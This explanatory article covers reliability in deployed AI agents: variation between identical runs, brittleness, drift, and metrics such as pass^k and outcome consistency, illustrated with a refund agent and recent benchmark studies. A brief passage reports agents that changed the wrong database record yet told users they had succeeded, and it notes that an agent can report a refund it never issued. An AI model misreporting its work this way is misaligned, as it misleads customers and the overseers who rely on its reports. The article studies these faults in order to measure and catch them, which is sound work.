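# Reliability problems in deployed AI agents: drift, inconsistency between runs, and the limits of explaining what agents do

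## What an AI agent is and the ways its behaviour can be unreliable

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results until it stops. A language model alone only produces text, but tools let it query a database, edit files or pay out money. Banks, software firms and hospitals already run such agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on systems in production or pilot use. The top development challenge was reliability, which the study defines as "consistent correct behavior over time". An agent can be unreliable in several different ways, and telling them apart requires some understanding of how an agent works.

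### The agent loop

An online shop might give its customer-service agent four tools, for looking up orders, fetching the refund policy, issuing refunds and handing cases to staff. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle ordered 35 days ago and delivered 21 days ago.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one round of the loop as S → Y → A → O → S′, and use a refund dispute as their own illustration. Applied to the kettle, the round goes like this:

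1. The state, S, holds everything the system has available: the customer's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, the list of tools, and outside conditions such as the contents of the order database. The software writes the relevant parts out as one long text, the context. The model receives nothing else.
2. The model produces an output, Y, one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one). For each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token joins the context for the next.
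3. The software parses Y into an action, A. Here the action is a tool call: look up order 12345.
4. The tool runs and returns an observation, O: one kettle, $40, delivered 21 days ago. This result depends on the call and also on what the database contains at that moment.
5. The software adds the output, the call and the result to the state, which becomes S′, and the next round starts.

The kettle refund might take four rounds, in which the agent looks up the order, fetches the policy, issues the refund and tells the customer. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls before that happens. Each round builds on the text of the rounds before it, so a small early difference can grow. If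 the model opens with a clarifying question instead of an order lookup, the context for every later round is different.

A run is one complete execution of an agent on one task. Its trace is the stored record of inputs, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and timings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight-booking agent to distinguish the trace from the outcome. The trace may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds and order changes, and graded the final contents of the databases. In some failed runs, the agent changed the wrong record or set the wrong status but still reported success.

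### What the harness adds

The harness is all the software around the model: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tool definitions, memory handling, retries and default settings. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, how the system recovers from failures and when a run may stop. In Codex, for example, the harness supplies instructions, a list of tools, a description of file and network permissions and the current working folder before the user's request reaches the model. When the conversation grows too long for the model to process, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step Bolin calls compaction.

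For the refund agent, these are business decisions, whether or not anyone treated them that way. They include whether the whole policy goes into the context or only two retrieved paragraphs, whether a lookup that times out is retried, and whether the refund tool can pay out $400 without approval.

The choice of harness can change results considerably. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 mobile programming tasks in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. That is one success against six, so the sixfold ratio is uncertain. It is clear how a harness can affect results, though. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change the available tools, how context is handled or when the agent stops, so an operator can keep the same model and still end up with a different agent.

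### Four faults

Under the shop's policy, the customer should get the refund. The agent can go wrong in four ways, and detecting each one requires a different comparison.

| Fault | What the refund agent does | Comparison that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Approves the request on three runs and refuses it on two, with nothing changed in between | Repeated runs on the same input |
| Brittleness | Approves "please refund my kettle" but refuses "I'd like my money back for the kettle" | Runs on rewordings with the same meaning |
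| Drift | Approved such requests in March and refuses most of them in June | Recent runs against a baseline, meaning a stored sample of earlier behaviour |
| Being consistently wrong | Counts the 30 days from the order date and refuses every time | Runs against the correct decision |

The three-to-two split comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses the example of an airline's refund agent to show why inconsistency is more than a nuisance. Two customers in identical circumstances receive opposite answers, and the airline may have to defend the difference in public or in court.

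An agent that is consistently wrong will pass any test that only checks whether repeated runs agree. But it is often the easiest of the four to fix. Every trace contains the same miscalculated date, so someone reading a handful of them should find the mistake, and a clearer instruction may be enough to fix it.

Drift also happens within a single long task. Rabanser and colleagues cite the 2023 preview of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose persona shifted over long conversations until Microsoft capped their length. A refund agent with the same weakness might refuse an invalid claim at the start of a chat and grant it forty messages later, with no new facts to justify the change.

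Inconsistency is easy to mistake for brittleness or drift. Suppose the agent approves the kettle refund on 60% of runs, regardless of the wording or the month. Someone who tries two wordings once each has a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of getting different answers, and may well conclude that the wording caused the difference. One run in March and one in June are just as likely to differ, which could look like drift. An operator therefore needs to know how much identical runs vary before attributing a difference to the wording or the date.

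### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Two AI agents can have the same accuracy but differ in how consistent they are between runs. For example, a shop might test two refund agents on ten kinds of request in equal numbers. The first always handles six kinds correctly and always fails on the other four. The second has a 60% chance of success on each request, whatever its kind. Both have an accuracy of 60%. If each request is run five times, the first agent succeeds on all five runs for 60% of requests, while the second does so for about 8% (0.6 multiplied by itself five times). The shop can use the first agent for the six kinds it handles correctly and send the other four to staff. It can't divide the second agent's work this way, because that agent is equally likely to fail on every kind.

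Brittleness and drift can produce the same average success rate. An agent that handles 80% of requests in standard wording and 40% of requests in other wording averages 60% if customers use the two about equally often. An agent whose success rate falls steadily from 75% to 45% over a year also averages 60%.

Li and colleagues measured the same effect by running each of their 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B on 51.7%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap widens to 37 points when only tasks completed on all 20 runs are counted, with Claude Opus 5 at 47.5% and Qwen3.8-27B at 10.9%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so it was able to do most of them but did not do so consistently.

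A model's average score can also rise while it gets worse on some tasks, and a team that looked only at the average would have no reason to check for this. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on these business tasks. Its mean success rate on the 104 banking-support tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but it did worse on 28 of them. Some of those declines are surely noise, since fewer than half of all the changes, up or down, cleared the usual 95% threshold.

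An agent's average score can stay stable while its results on individual tasks change from run to run. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five models on 50 professional tasks, five times each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail, but the average score hardly changed because the gains and losses cancelled out. The percentages are rough, since the model with the highest figure, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 25% on the same measure in a separate round with a larger set of tasks. On a second benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), which covered two of the same models and three others, 68 of 180 recorded passes did not hold across five runs.

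### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, railways, car making and the process industries define a dependable system, and found four concerns that recur under different names.

Consistency is repeatable behaviour under the same conditions. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, and railway standards require the same predictability from interlocking, the mechanism that keeps trains off conflicting routes. For agents, the Princeton group looks at whether the outcome, the order and mix of actions, and the resources used stay the same between runs. An agent that uses fifty times as many tokens on one run as on the previous run of the same request is inconsistent, even if both runs reach the right answer.

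Robustness is how well a system performs when conditions depart from the normal. Manufacturers test aircraft equipment against extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning, and chemical engineers study how a small deviation in a process might spread through a plant. Performance should decline gradually instead of collapsing. A refund agent faces milder departures from the normal, such as an order lookup that times out, a database that starts writing dates in another format, or a customer who phrases a request unusually. Brittleness, in the sense of sensitivity to wording, is therefore one part of poor robustness.

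Predictability is a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. Nuclear engineers model failure modes in advance and estimate the probability of each, and many safety systems switch to a restricted safe mode when uncertainty passes a threshold. An agent would need accurate confidence scores. Nine in ten of the decisions it marks as 90% certain should be right, and its wrong decisions should tend to get lower scores than its right ones. The shop could then use the scores to decide which cases to pass to staff.

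Safety here means only how bad the consequences are when something goes wrong. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours but tolerates minor faults far more often. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop can reverse the decision the next day, but it can't take back a customer's address once the agent has given it to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs.

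The dimensions do not match the four faults exactly. An agent that refuses every valid refund gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so these measures can only supplement accuracy. Drift is not a separate dimension. It appears as a change in any of the measurements over time, so the Princeton group recommends repeating the tests at regular intervals.

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept this definition but argue that it cannot yet apply to agents. There is no agreement on whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by forbidden means, and agents have no fixed range of requests or stable set of operating conditions. They offer their measures as a working substitute until the field has these things.

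A model that never erred would be reliable, but short of that, greater capability does not guarantee reliability. The two 60% agents above show that accuracy does not fully measure reliability, and in the Princeton tests large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. More consistency is not always better, since a brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would be useless, but an agent that handles refunds should be consistent.

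### When the agent's action is final

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 100 of them wrong. If staff review its draft decisions before they take effect, they can correct most of the errors. If the agent issues and refuses refunds itself, 100 wrong decisions take effect each day. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton group's summary, similarly concludes that moderate reliability may be enough for a tool whose output people review, but that 90% success with unpredictable failures is unacceptable for an agent that acts alone.

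How well review protects against errors depends on the kind of error. If the agent is consistently wrong about slow deliveries, staff will notice and can concentrate on those orders. If its errors are random, they have to read all 1,000 drafts with equal care, which removes much of the labour saving. Reviewers also see one case at a time, so a refusal can look reasonable to someone who does not know that the agent approved an identical request an hour earlier.

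In 68% of the deployed systems studied by Pan and colleagues, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and even agents that served outside customers typically supported an expert who checked the output. The data are from 2025 and the respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks, so the percentages are weak evidence of current practice.

Air Canada's website chatbot had no such check. It told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, so he bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral. The airline refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said and ordered it to pay damages. One conversation is not enough to tell whether the chatbot gave every customer that answer or only this one. The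 airline would have had to ask it the same question many times to find out.

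## How to measure variation between identical runs

An operator can measure inconsistency by giving an agent the same tasks several times, changing nothing in between, and comparing the runs. The comparison should cover whether each run succeeded, which tools the agent called and in what order, the arguments it passed (such as the order number and amount in a refund call), and what each run cost.

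### Setting up the runs

1. Choose tasks with one correct result and write that result down. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, worded each customer's instructions so that the company's policy allowed only one outcome. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones that rarely or never succeeded for ambiguity. Mistakes still got through. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

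2. Fix the model version, the harness and the settings. The right temperature depends on the question. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could, to remove the random choice of tokens as a source of variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used 1.0, the default of most providers, to measure agents as companies deploy them. An operator will usually want the production setting.

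3. Restore the same starting state before every run. If the first run refunds the kettle, the second will find an order that already has a refund. Yagubyan used simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. In τ-bench a second language model plays the customer, so the measured variation includes the customer's changing replies.

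4. Run each task n times and keep every trace. The formulas below assume that runs are independent, and hidden conditions can break that assumption, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when the servers are quiet and 50% when they are busy, and each condition holds half the time. Its average is 70%. If all five runs of a task happen within the same minute, all five succeed 31% of the time, against 17% for independent runs, so the agent looks steadier than it is. It is safer to go through the whole task list once, then start again, than to run each task five times in a row.

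### Success on every run, or on at least one

The simplest measures count successes. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k came from programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working program among several attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct answer.

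If c of n runs succeeded, the estimates for one task are:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose the refund agent correctly approves the kettle refund on three of five runs. Those five runs form C(5, 2) = 10 pairs. Three pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. One pair contains only failures, so pass@2 is 0.9.

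Estimating pass^k as (c/n)^k, which gives 0.36 here, produces values that are too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same success can be counted several times. For an agent with a true success rate of 70%, pass^5 is 0.168, but this estimate averages 0.31 when computed from five runs.

The correct formula gives noisy estimates when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 8 of 10 runs, for which the formula puts pass^8 at 2.2%. With nine successes the estimate would be 20%, and with seven it would be zero. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the true pass^8 is about 17%. Li and colleagues plotted the shortcut because the correct formula gives zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. Keeping k well below n avoids most of the problem. Twenty runs are enough for a usable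 pass^5 averaged over many tasks, but ten runs are too few for pass^8.

The count n must also include only complete runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes an evaluation tool that counted each of a program's unit tests as a separate attempt. A program that passed 4 of its 10 tests got a pass@5 of 0.98, and one that passed 2 of 5 got a perfect score, although each program was a single failed attempt.

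### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures how close an agent comes to always succeeding or always failing at each task. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's score, 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's outcome consistency is the mean of this score over all tasks.

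Two agents with the same accuracy show how the measures differ. Agent A always succeeds on seven of ten tasks and always fails on the other three. Agent B has a 70% chance of success on each task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass^5 | 0.70 | 0.7⁵ = 0.168 |
| pass@5 | 0.70 | 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16 |

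Retrying doesn't help agent A, whose pass@5 is the same as its success rate. Agent B almost always succeeds within five attempts, which helps if failed attempts do no harm and someone can tell which attempt was right. Neither condition holds for an agent that pays out refunds by itself.

Analysts have to compute each measure separately for every task and then average the results. An analyst who first averages agent A's results to 70% and then computes 0.7⁵ will get 0.168, which is the figure for agent B.

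The table uses true success rates, which an operator has to estimate from a few runs. With five runs per task, the plain estimate of agent B's outcome consistency averages about 0.33, twice the true value. Testing more tasks doesn't reduce this error, which depends only on the number of runs per task. With 20 runs per task, the error shrinks to about 0.04.

Outcome consistency is the probability that two runs of a task agree minus the probability that they disagree. The plain formula overestimates it because it also pairs each run with itself, and a run always agrees with itself. With five runs, these self-pairs are a fifth of all pairs, so agent B's expected score is 1/5 + 4/5 × 0.16, or 0.328, instead of 0.16.

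Leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias. The formula becomes 1 − 4 × n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p), where p is now the observed success rate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to the variance between runs. For the kettle, with three successes and two failures, four pairs of runs agree and six disagree, so the score is −0.2. An analyst should leave a single task's negative score as it is, because rounding it up to zero would bring back some of the bias.

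The formula in the February 2026 preprint by Rabanser and colleagues is worth checking before use, because it divides the variance by p(1 − p) instead of by 1/4. With five runs, every task with mixed results scores about −0.25, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. In a later version of the paper, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a mistake in the earlier calculation.

### Comparing actions, arguments and costs

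Two runs can reach the same result in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that sometimes checks stock before charging the customer's card and sometimes charges first. Both orders work if nothing interrupts the run, but if the agent charges first and is interrupted before it checks stock, the customer can end up paying for an item the shop does not have.

Edit distance measures differences in the order of actions. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one action sequence into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1, which the analyst averages over all pairs of runs. Suppose the refund agent produces these three runs:

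- Run 1: look up order, fetch policy, issue refund
- Run 2: fetch policy, look up order, issue refund
- Run 3: look up order, fetch policy, hand case to staff

Turning run 1 into run 2 takes two edits, so their similarity is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Turning run 1 into run 3 takes one edit, which gives a similarity of 0.67.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each tool appears in two runs, ignoring order. The analyst converts the runs into tool proportions, P and Q, and averages them to get M = (P + Q)/2. The divergence is ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all tools. It is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the runs have no tool in common, and the similarity is 1 minus the divergence. Runs 1 and 2 use the same tools equally often, so their similarity is 1. Runs 1 and 3 share two of their three calls, so their similarity is 0.67.

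Comparing the two measures shows whether an agent varies in which tools it uses or only in their order. Neither measure accounts for how much an action matters. By edit distance, run 1 is closer to run 3, where the customer gets no refund, than to run 2, which differs only in that the agent read the policy first. An operator should therefore check the calls that change something, such as refunds and cancellations, separately from the overall similarity.

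To compare tool arguments, Yagubyan lines up two runs step by step and divides the number of name-and-value pairs they share by the number of distinct pairs in either. If one run refunds $40 on order 12345 and another refunds $45 on the same order, they share one pair out of three, a score of 0.33. When the runs call different tools at a step, that step scores zero, so calling the same tools in a different sequence also lowers the score. The measure also counts "Alice" and "alice" as different, even if the contact search ignores capital letters. Converting names and dates to a standard form before comparing removes many of these spurious differences. Refund amounts and account numbers should match exactly.

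Resource consistency is based on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The analyst computes it for each resource (tokens, time, money, number of calls), averages the results and takes exp(−average), so an agent that uses the same resources in every run scores 1. If four runs use 5,000 tokens each and a fifth uses 50,000, the mean is 14,000, the standard deviation is about 20,100 and the score for tokens is 0.24. Rabanser and colleagues include only successful runs, because a run that fails early uses fewer resources only by stopping short. Operators also pay for failed runs, so it makes sense to record those costs separately.

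### Why exact text matching is a poor test

Software testers often check that a program's output matches a stored copy. This test nearly always fails for agents. In Yagubyan's experiments, fewer than 5% of final replies matched word for word, even when the tool calls were in the same order. Two replies can report the same result in different words, such as "I've refunded $40 to your card" and "Your $40 refund is on its way."

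Two runs can also produce the same text but take different actions, since an agent may report a refund that it never issued. Yao and colleagues therefore compare the final database with the correct one and check that the reply contains the necessary facts, such as the amount of a refund. This method allows for different wording and catches false reports, but it can miss a rule broken along the way. For example, an agent would pass if it returned the right item without first asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires. Rules about the process therefore have to be checked against the trace.

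### How many runs to make

The number of runs needed depends on what the operator wants to learn. To estimate an average success rate across many kinds of request, adding new tasks often helps more than repeating runs. The variance of the average is (b + w/n) / M, where M is the number of tasks, n is the number of runs per task, b is the variance in success rates between tasks, and w is the average variance between runs of the same task. Agent A has b = 0.21 and w = 0, so repeating its tasks would add no precision. Agent B has b = 0 and w = 0.21, so a repeated run adds as much precision as a run on a new task.

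Zhou and colleagues measured the variance between problems (b) and between runs of the same problem (w) for 16 models on 99 programming problems. About 80% of problems passed on all five runs or failed on all five, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. The most economical number of runs per problem is the square root of (w/b) × (cost of a new problem / cost of a run). On their data, five runs were best if writing and checking a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. The models gave single answers at a low temperature, without tools. Agents that take many steps may vary more between runs, in which case repetition would help more. A small pilot with two or three runs of each task is a sensible way to start, because it gives a rough estimate of b and w.

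Measuring reliability on a single important task takes far more runs. If an agent succeeds five times out of five, an operator can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that task is above 55%. At the same confidence level, 20 successes in a row raise that minimum to 86%, and 59 raise it to 95%. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero in all these cases, and Milletarì and Kundu warn against reading that as certainty.

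Detecting a small difference between two versions of an agent takes many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), as reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), calculates that detecting a gain of two percentage points on a set of 500 programming tasks takes about 9 runs of each task. Detecting a gain of one point takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

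*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the configurations being compared. If that share is r, averaging scores to a reliability of 0.8 (a common threshold) takes 4(1 − r)/r runs. That means 4 runs if r is 0.5 and 16 if it is 0.2. The correlation can also compare tasks instead of configurations. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that it then reflects both the spread of task difficulty and the agent's consistency, so adding some very easy and very hard tasks can raise it without any change in the agent.

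For a refund agent, a reasonable plan would be to run every task three times as a pilot, then run any task where a failure would be expensive at least 20 times.

### Computing the uncertainty

Twenty runs of one task provide less evidence about how an agent handles customers in general than single runs of twenty different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average success rate of 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3 points. The 95% confidence interval was therefore about 34% to 63%, rather than 43% to 53%.

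The standard error of a measure averaged over tasks is the standard deviation of the per-task values divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The bootstrap is an alternative that also works for more complicated measures. The analyst draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each chosen task together, recomputes the average, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval.

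This calculation applies if the tasks stand for a wider range of requests. Sometimes the operator only wants to know how the agent does on these particular tasks, for instance because they cover every kind of request the shop accepts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, treats performance on the fixed set and performance on the wider range as separate quantities. For a fixed set, the uncertainty comes only from variation between runs. With five runs of each of its ten tasks, agent A's standard error is zero for those tasks but about 15 percentage points for new ones. Pooling all 50 runs gives 6.5 points, which is wrong for both purposes. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and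 twice the correct width for the fixed set.

When comparing two versions on the same tasks, the analyst should look at which tasks changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved if every run succeeds, then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that switched category. If 12 tasks became consistently solved and 3 no longer were, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time. If 22 improved and 13 got worse, the net gain would also be nine tasks, but that figure would be about 18%.

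### When consistency is unwanted or misleading

For brainstorming and other work that benefits from variety, Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out the measures that conflict with an agent's purpose, or using them only for diagnosis. But even open-ended work usually has requirements that every run should meet. A travel agent may suggest Lisbon on one run and Porto on the next, but both suggestions should fit the customer's budget and dates. If success means meeting those requirements, outcome consistency is still useful, and the operator can ignore differences in the action sequence.

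Outcome consistency is also high for agents that always fail, so an agent's score can fall as it improves. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time. The pass^k metric avoids this problem because an agent that always fails scores zero, but a low pass^k does not show whether the agent is unable to do the tasks or succeeds only some of the time.

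The clearest report may be how many tasks the agent solved in every run, in only some runs and in no runs. For agent A, these counts are 7, 0 and 3. For agent B, with five runs per task, they would typically be about 2, 8 and 0.

Counting successes and failures also misses an agent that is wrong in a different way each time. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave different incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked the same question. Their formula for outcome consistency would give this chatbot a perfect score of 1, because it treats ten wrong answers as ten identical failures, even though they suggest that a low score would have exposed the problem. To catch such cases, an operator has to compare the actual results, for example by counting how many pairs of runs gave the same answer or left the database in the same state.

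## How much agents vary and where their runs diverge

τ-bench provided early figures on inconsistency in 2024. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed 60% of the simulated retail tasks on a single attempt but only 38% on all four attempts. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, the second figure would have been about 13% (0.604⁴). If it had always solved the same tasks, the figure would have stayed at 60%. The actual figure fell in between because GPT-4o solved some tasks every time and others only on some runs.

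Rabanser and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models on two benchmarks. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied a documentation assistant already in use (*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*). Yagubyan (2026) compared individual tool calls in a simulated office.

### How often the result changes

Rabanser and colleagues tested models on the 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The models were from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They report running each task five times.

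Users can't set the temperature to zero on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The six models that the study classes as reasoning models ran at their default settings, so sampling may explain part of their variation. Numerical effects on the servers can make runs differ even at temperature zero. In GAIA, the web can also change between runs.

The table gives results for seven of the models. They come from the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, on its *Provider* page for Google, its *Benchmark* page for GAIA and its pages on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. Outcome consistency ranges from 0 to 1.

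| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA outcome consistency | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench outcome consistency | τ-bench tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 0.84 | 81% | 0.86 | 4 of 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.83 | 82% | 0.79 | 6 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.60 | 79% | 0.83 | 5 of 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 0.73 | 72% | 0.66 | 10 of 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0.73 | 59% | 0.73 | 8 of 26 |
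| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 0.58 | 60% | 0.79 | 6 of 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13% | 0.84 | 21% | 0.76 | 7 of 26 |

The last column is calculated from the published scores. It assumes three runs per task, because the τ-bench accuracies are all multiples of 1/78 (26 tasks times three runs), which five runs would not produce. One mixed task lowers the consistency score by about 0.03, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on τ-bench is one task.

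On GAIA, the 15 models scored between 0.58 and 0.84. GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 means that one of two randomly chosen runs of the same question succeeded and the other failed 25% of the time if each question was run five times, or 30% if it was run three times. The dashboard listed the same 15 agents in November 2026, so it has no results for models released after May.

Gupta and colleagues studied an assistant that answers questions about software products. It decides what to search for in the documentation, how many searches to run at once and when to stop, and then writes an answer. They ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings, and checked whether the assistant retrieved the page known to contain the answer.

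The assistant found the right page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. That leaves 18.5% of questions, about 137, where it found the page in some runs and missed it in others. On those questions, a single run had a 57% chance of finding the page on average.

These results are fairly stable by the Princeton measure. The other 81.5% of questions had the same result on all ten runs, which puts outcome consistency at 0.815 or higher, near the top of the GAIA range. The final answers varied more. When Gupta and colleagues had an LLM judge compare them in pairs, 24% of the 33,255 pairs did not convey the same answer. At most about 10% of pairs can have disagreed on whether the page was found, so checking only whether the agent found the page would have missed much of the variation.

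### Same tools, different order and arguments

All 15 models in the Princeton tests were more consistent between runs in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the tracker gives a similarity of 0.84 for the mix and 0.70 for the order. Rabanser and colleagues call this the "what but not when" pattern and conclude that agents need more stable planning.

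Part of the gap comes from how the measures work. If one run consists of two searches and another of four, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. The sequence scores only 0.5, because turning the shorter run into the longer one takes two insertions, even though the order of actions is the same. Some of the apparent variation in order is therefore variation in the number of actions.

The cost of a run also varied, especially on GAIA. GPT-5.5's resource score was 0.61 on GAIA, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean, and 0.84 on τ-bench, which corresponds to about 17% of the mean. Most models' costs were less predictable on the harder GAIA questions, where Claude and Gemini models also took many more actions.

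Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact, booking a meeting or valuing an inventory, which produced 1,140 traces. Between runs, the order of tool calls had an average similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.69 for their arguments. An agent would typically search the contacts and then send an email on every run, but phrase the search or the message differently.

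The scoring causes part of this gap too, because the argument score also falls when two runs call different tools at the same step.

Order was the less stable measure in the Princeton study and the more stable one in the office tasks. These findings may not conflict, because the studies use the same edit distance but compare it with different measures, and their tasks differ in length. Even the tasks that Yagubyan rated hard took an average of three tool calls, while GAIA's hardest questions need six or more steps. GPT-5.5's sequence score was 0.82 on τ-bench and 0.53 on GAIA, so order can be quite stable in short, structured work and much less stable in open-ended research.

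Variation in tool order was also associated with errors. Yagubyan scored every trace for correctness and split the model-task combinations at the median order similarity. The half with more consistent ordering was correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the other half. Argument similarity had no detectable relationship with correctness. Vague or difficult tasks could lower both stability and correctness, so the result does not show that stabilising the order would prevent errors. Ignoring arguments would also be risky in other work, where one of them may be the amount of a refund.

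The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. All were at least eleven months old when the paper appeared in April 2026, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current models.

### Where two runs first diverge

Gupta and colleagues lined up the traces for each of the 8,092 pairs of runs whose answers were not equivalent and recorded the first step at which the two runs acted differently.

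| First difference between the runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Routing: different tools or document collections | 476 | 5.9% |
| Retrieval: different number, type or content of searches | 3,555 | 43.9% |
| *of which: number of parallel searches in the first round* | *1,623* | *20.1%* |
| Reasoning: different intermediate reasoning | 1,374 | 17.0% |
| Trace depth: one run takes extra steps or search rounds | 990 | 12.2% |
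| Generation: same retrieval, different final answer | 1,454 | 18.0% |
| Miscellaneous | 243 | 3.0% |

In one example, a user asked about administrator and usage reporting in a product. One run started with four parallel searches, some of them about audit logs and analytics. Another started with three that focused on administrator reports and report types, so the two runs had different documents to work from.

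In 185 of the pairs in the generation row, the two runs followed the same steps but made directly contradictory factual claims. Even complete control over the searches would not have prevented those contradictions.

The table does not establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that search planning is the main cause of inconsistency. They looked for the first difference only in pairs of runs whose answers were not equivalent. If pairs with equivalent answers varied in their number of searches about as often, the number of searches would have little to do with whether the answers differed. The categories also depend on fixed similarity thresholds for when two searches or pieces of reasoning count as different, and the study did not test other thresholds.

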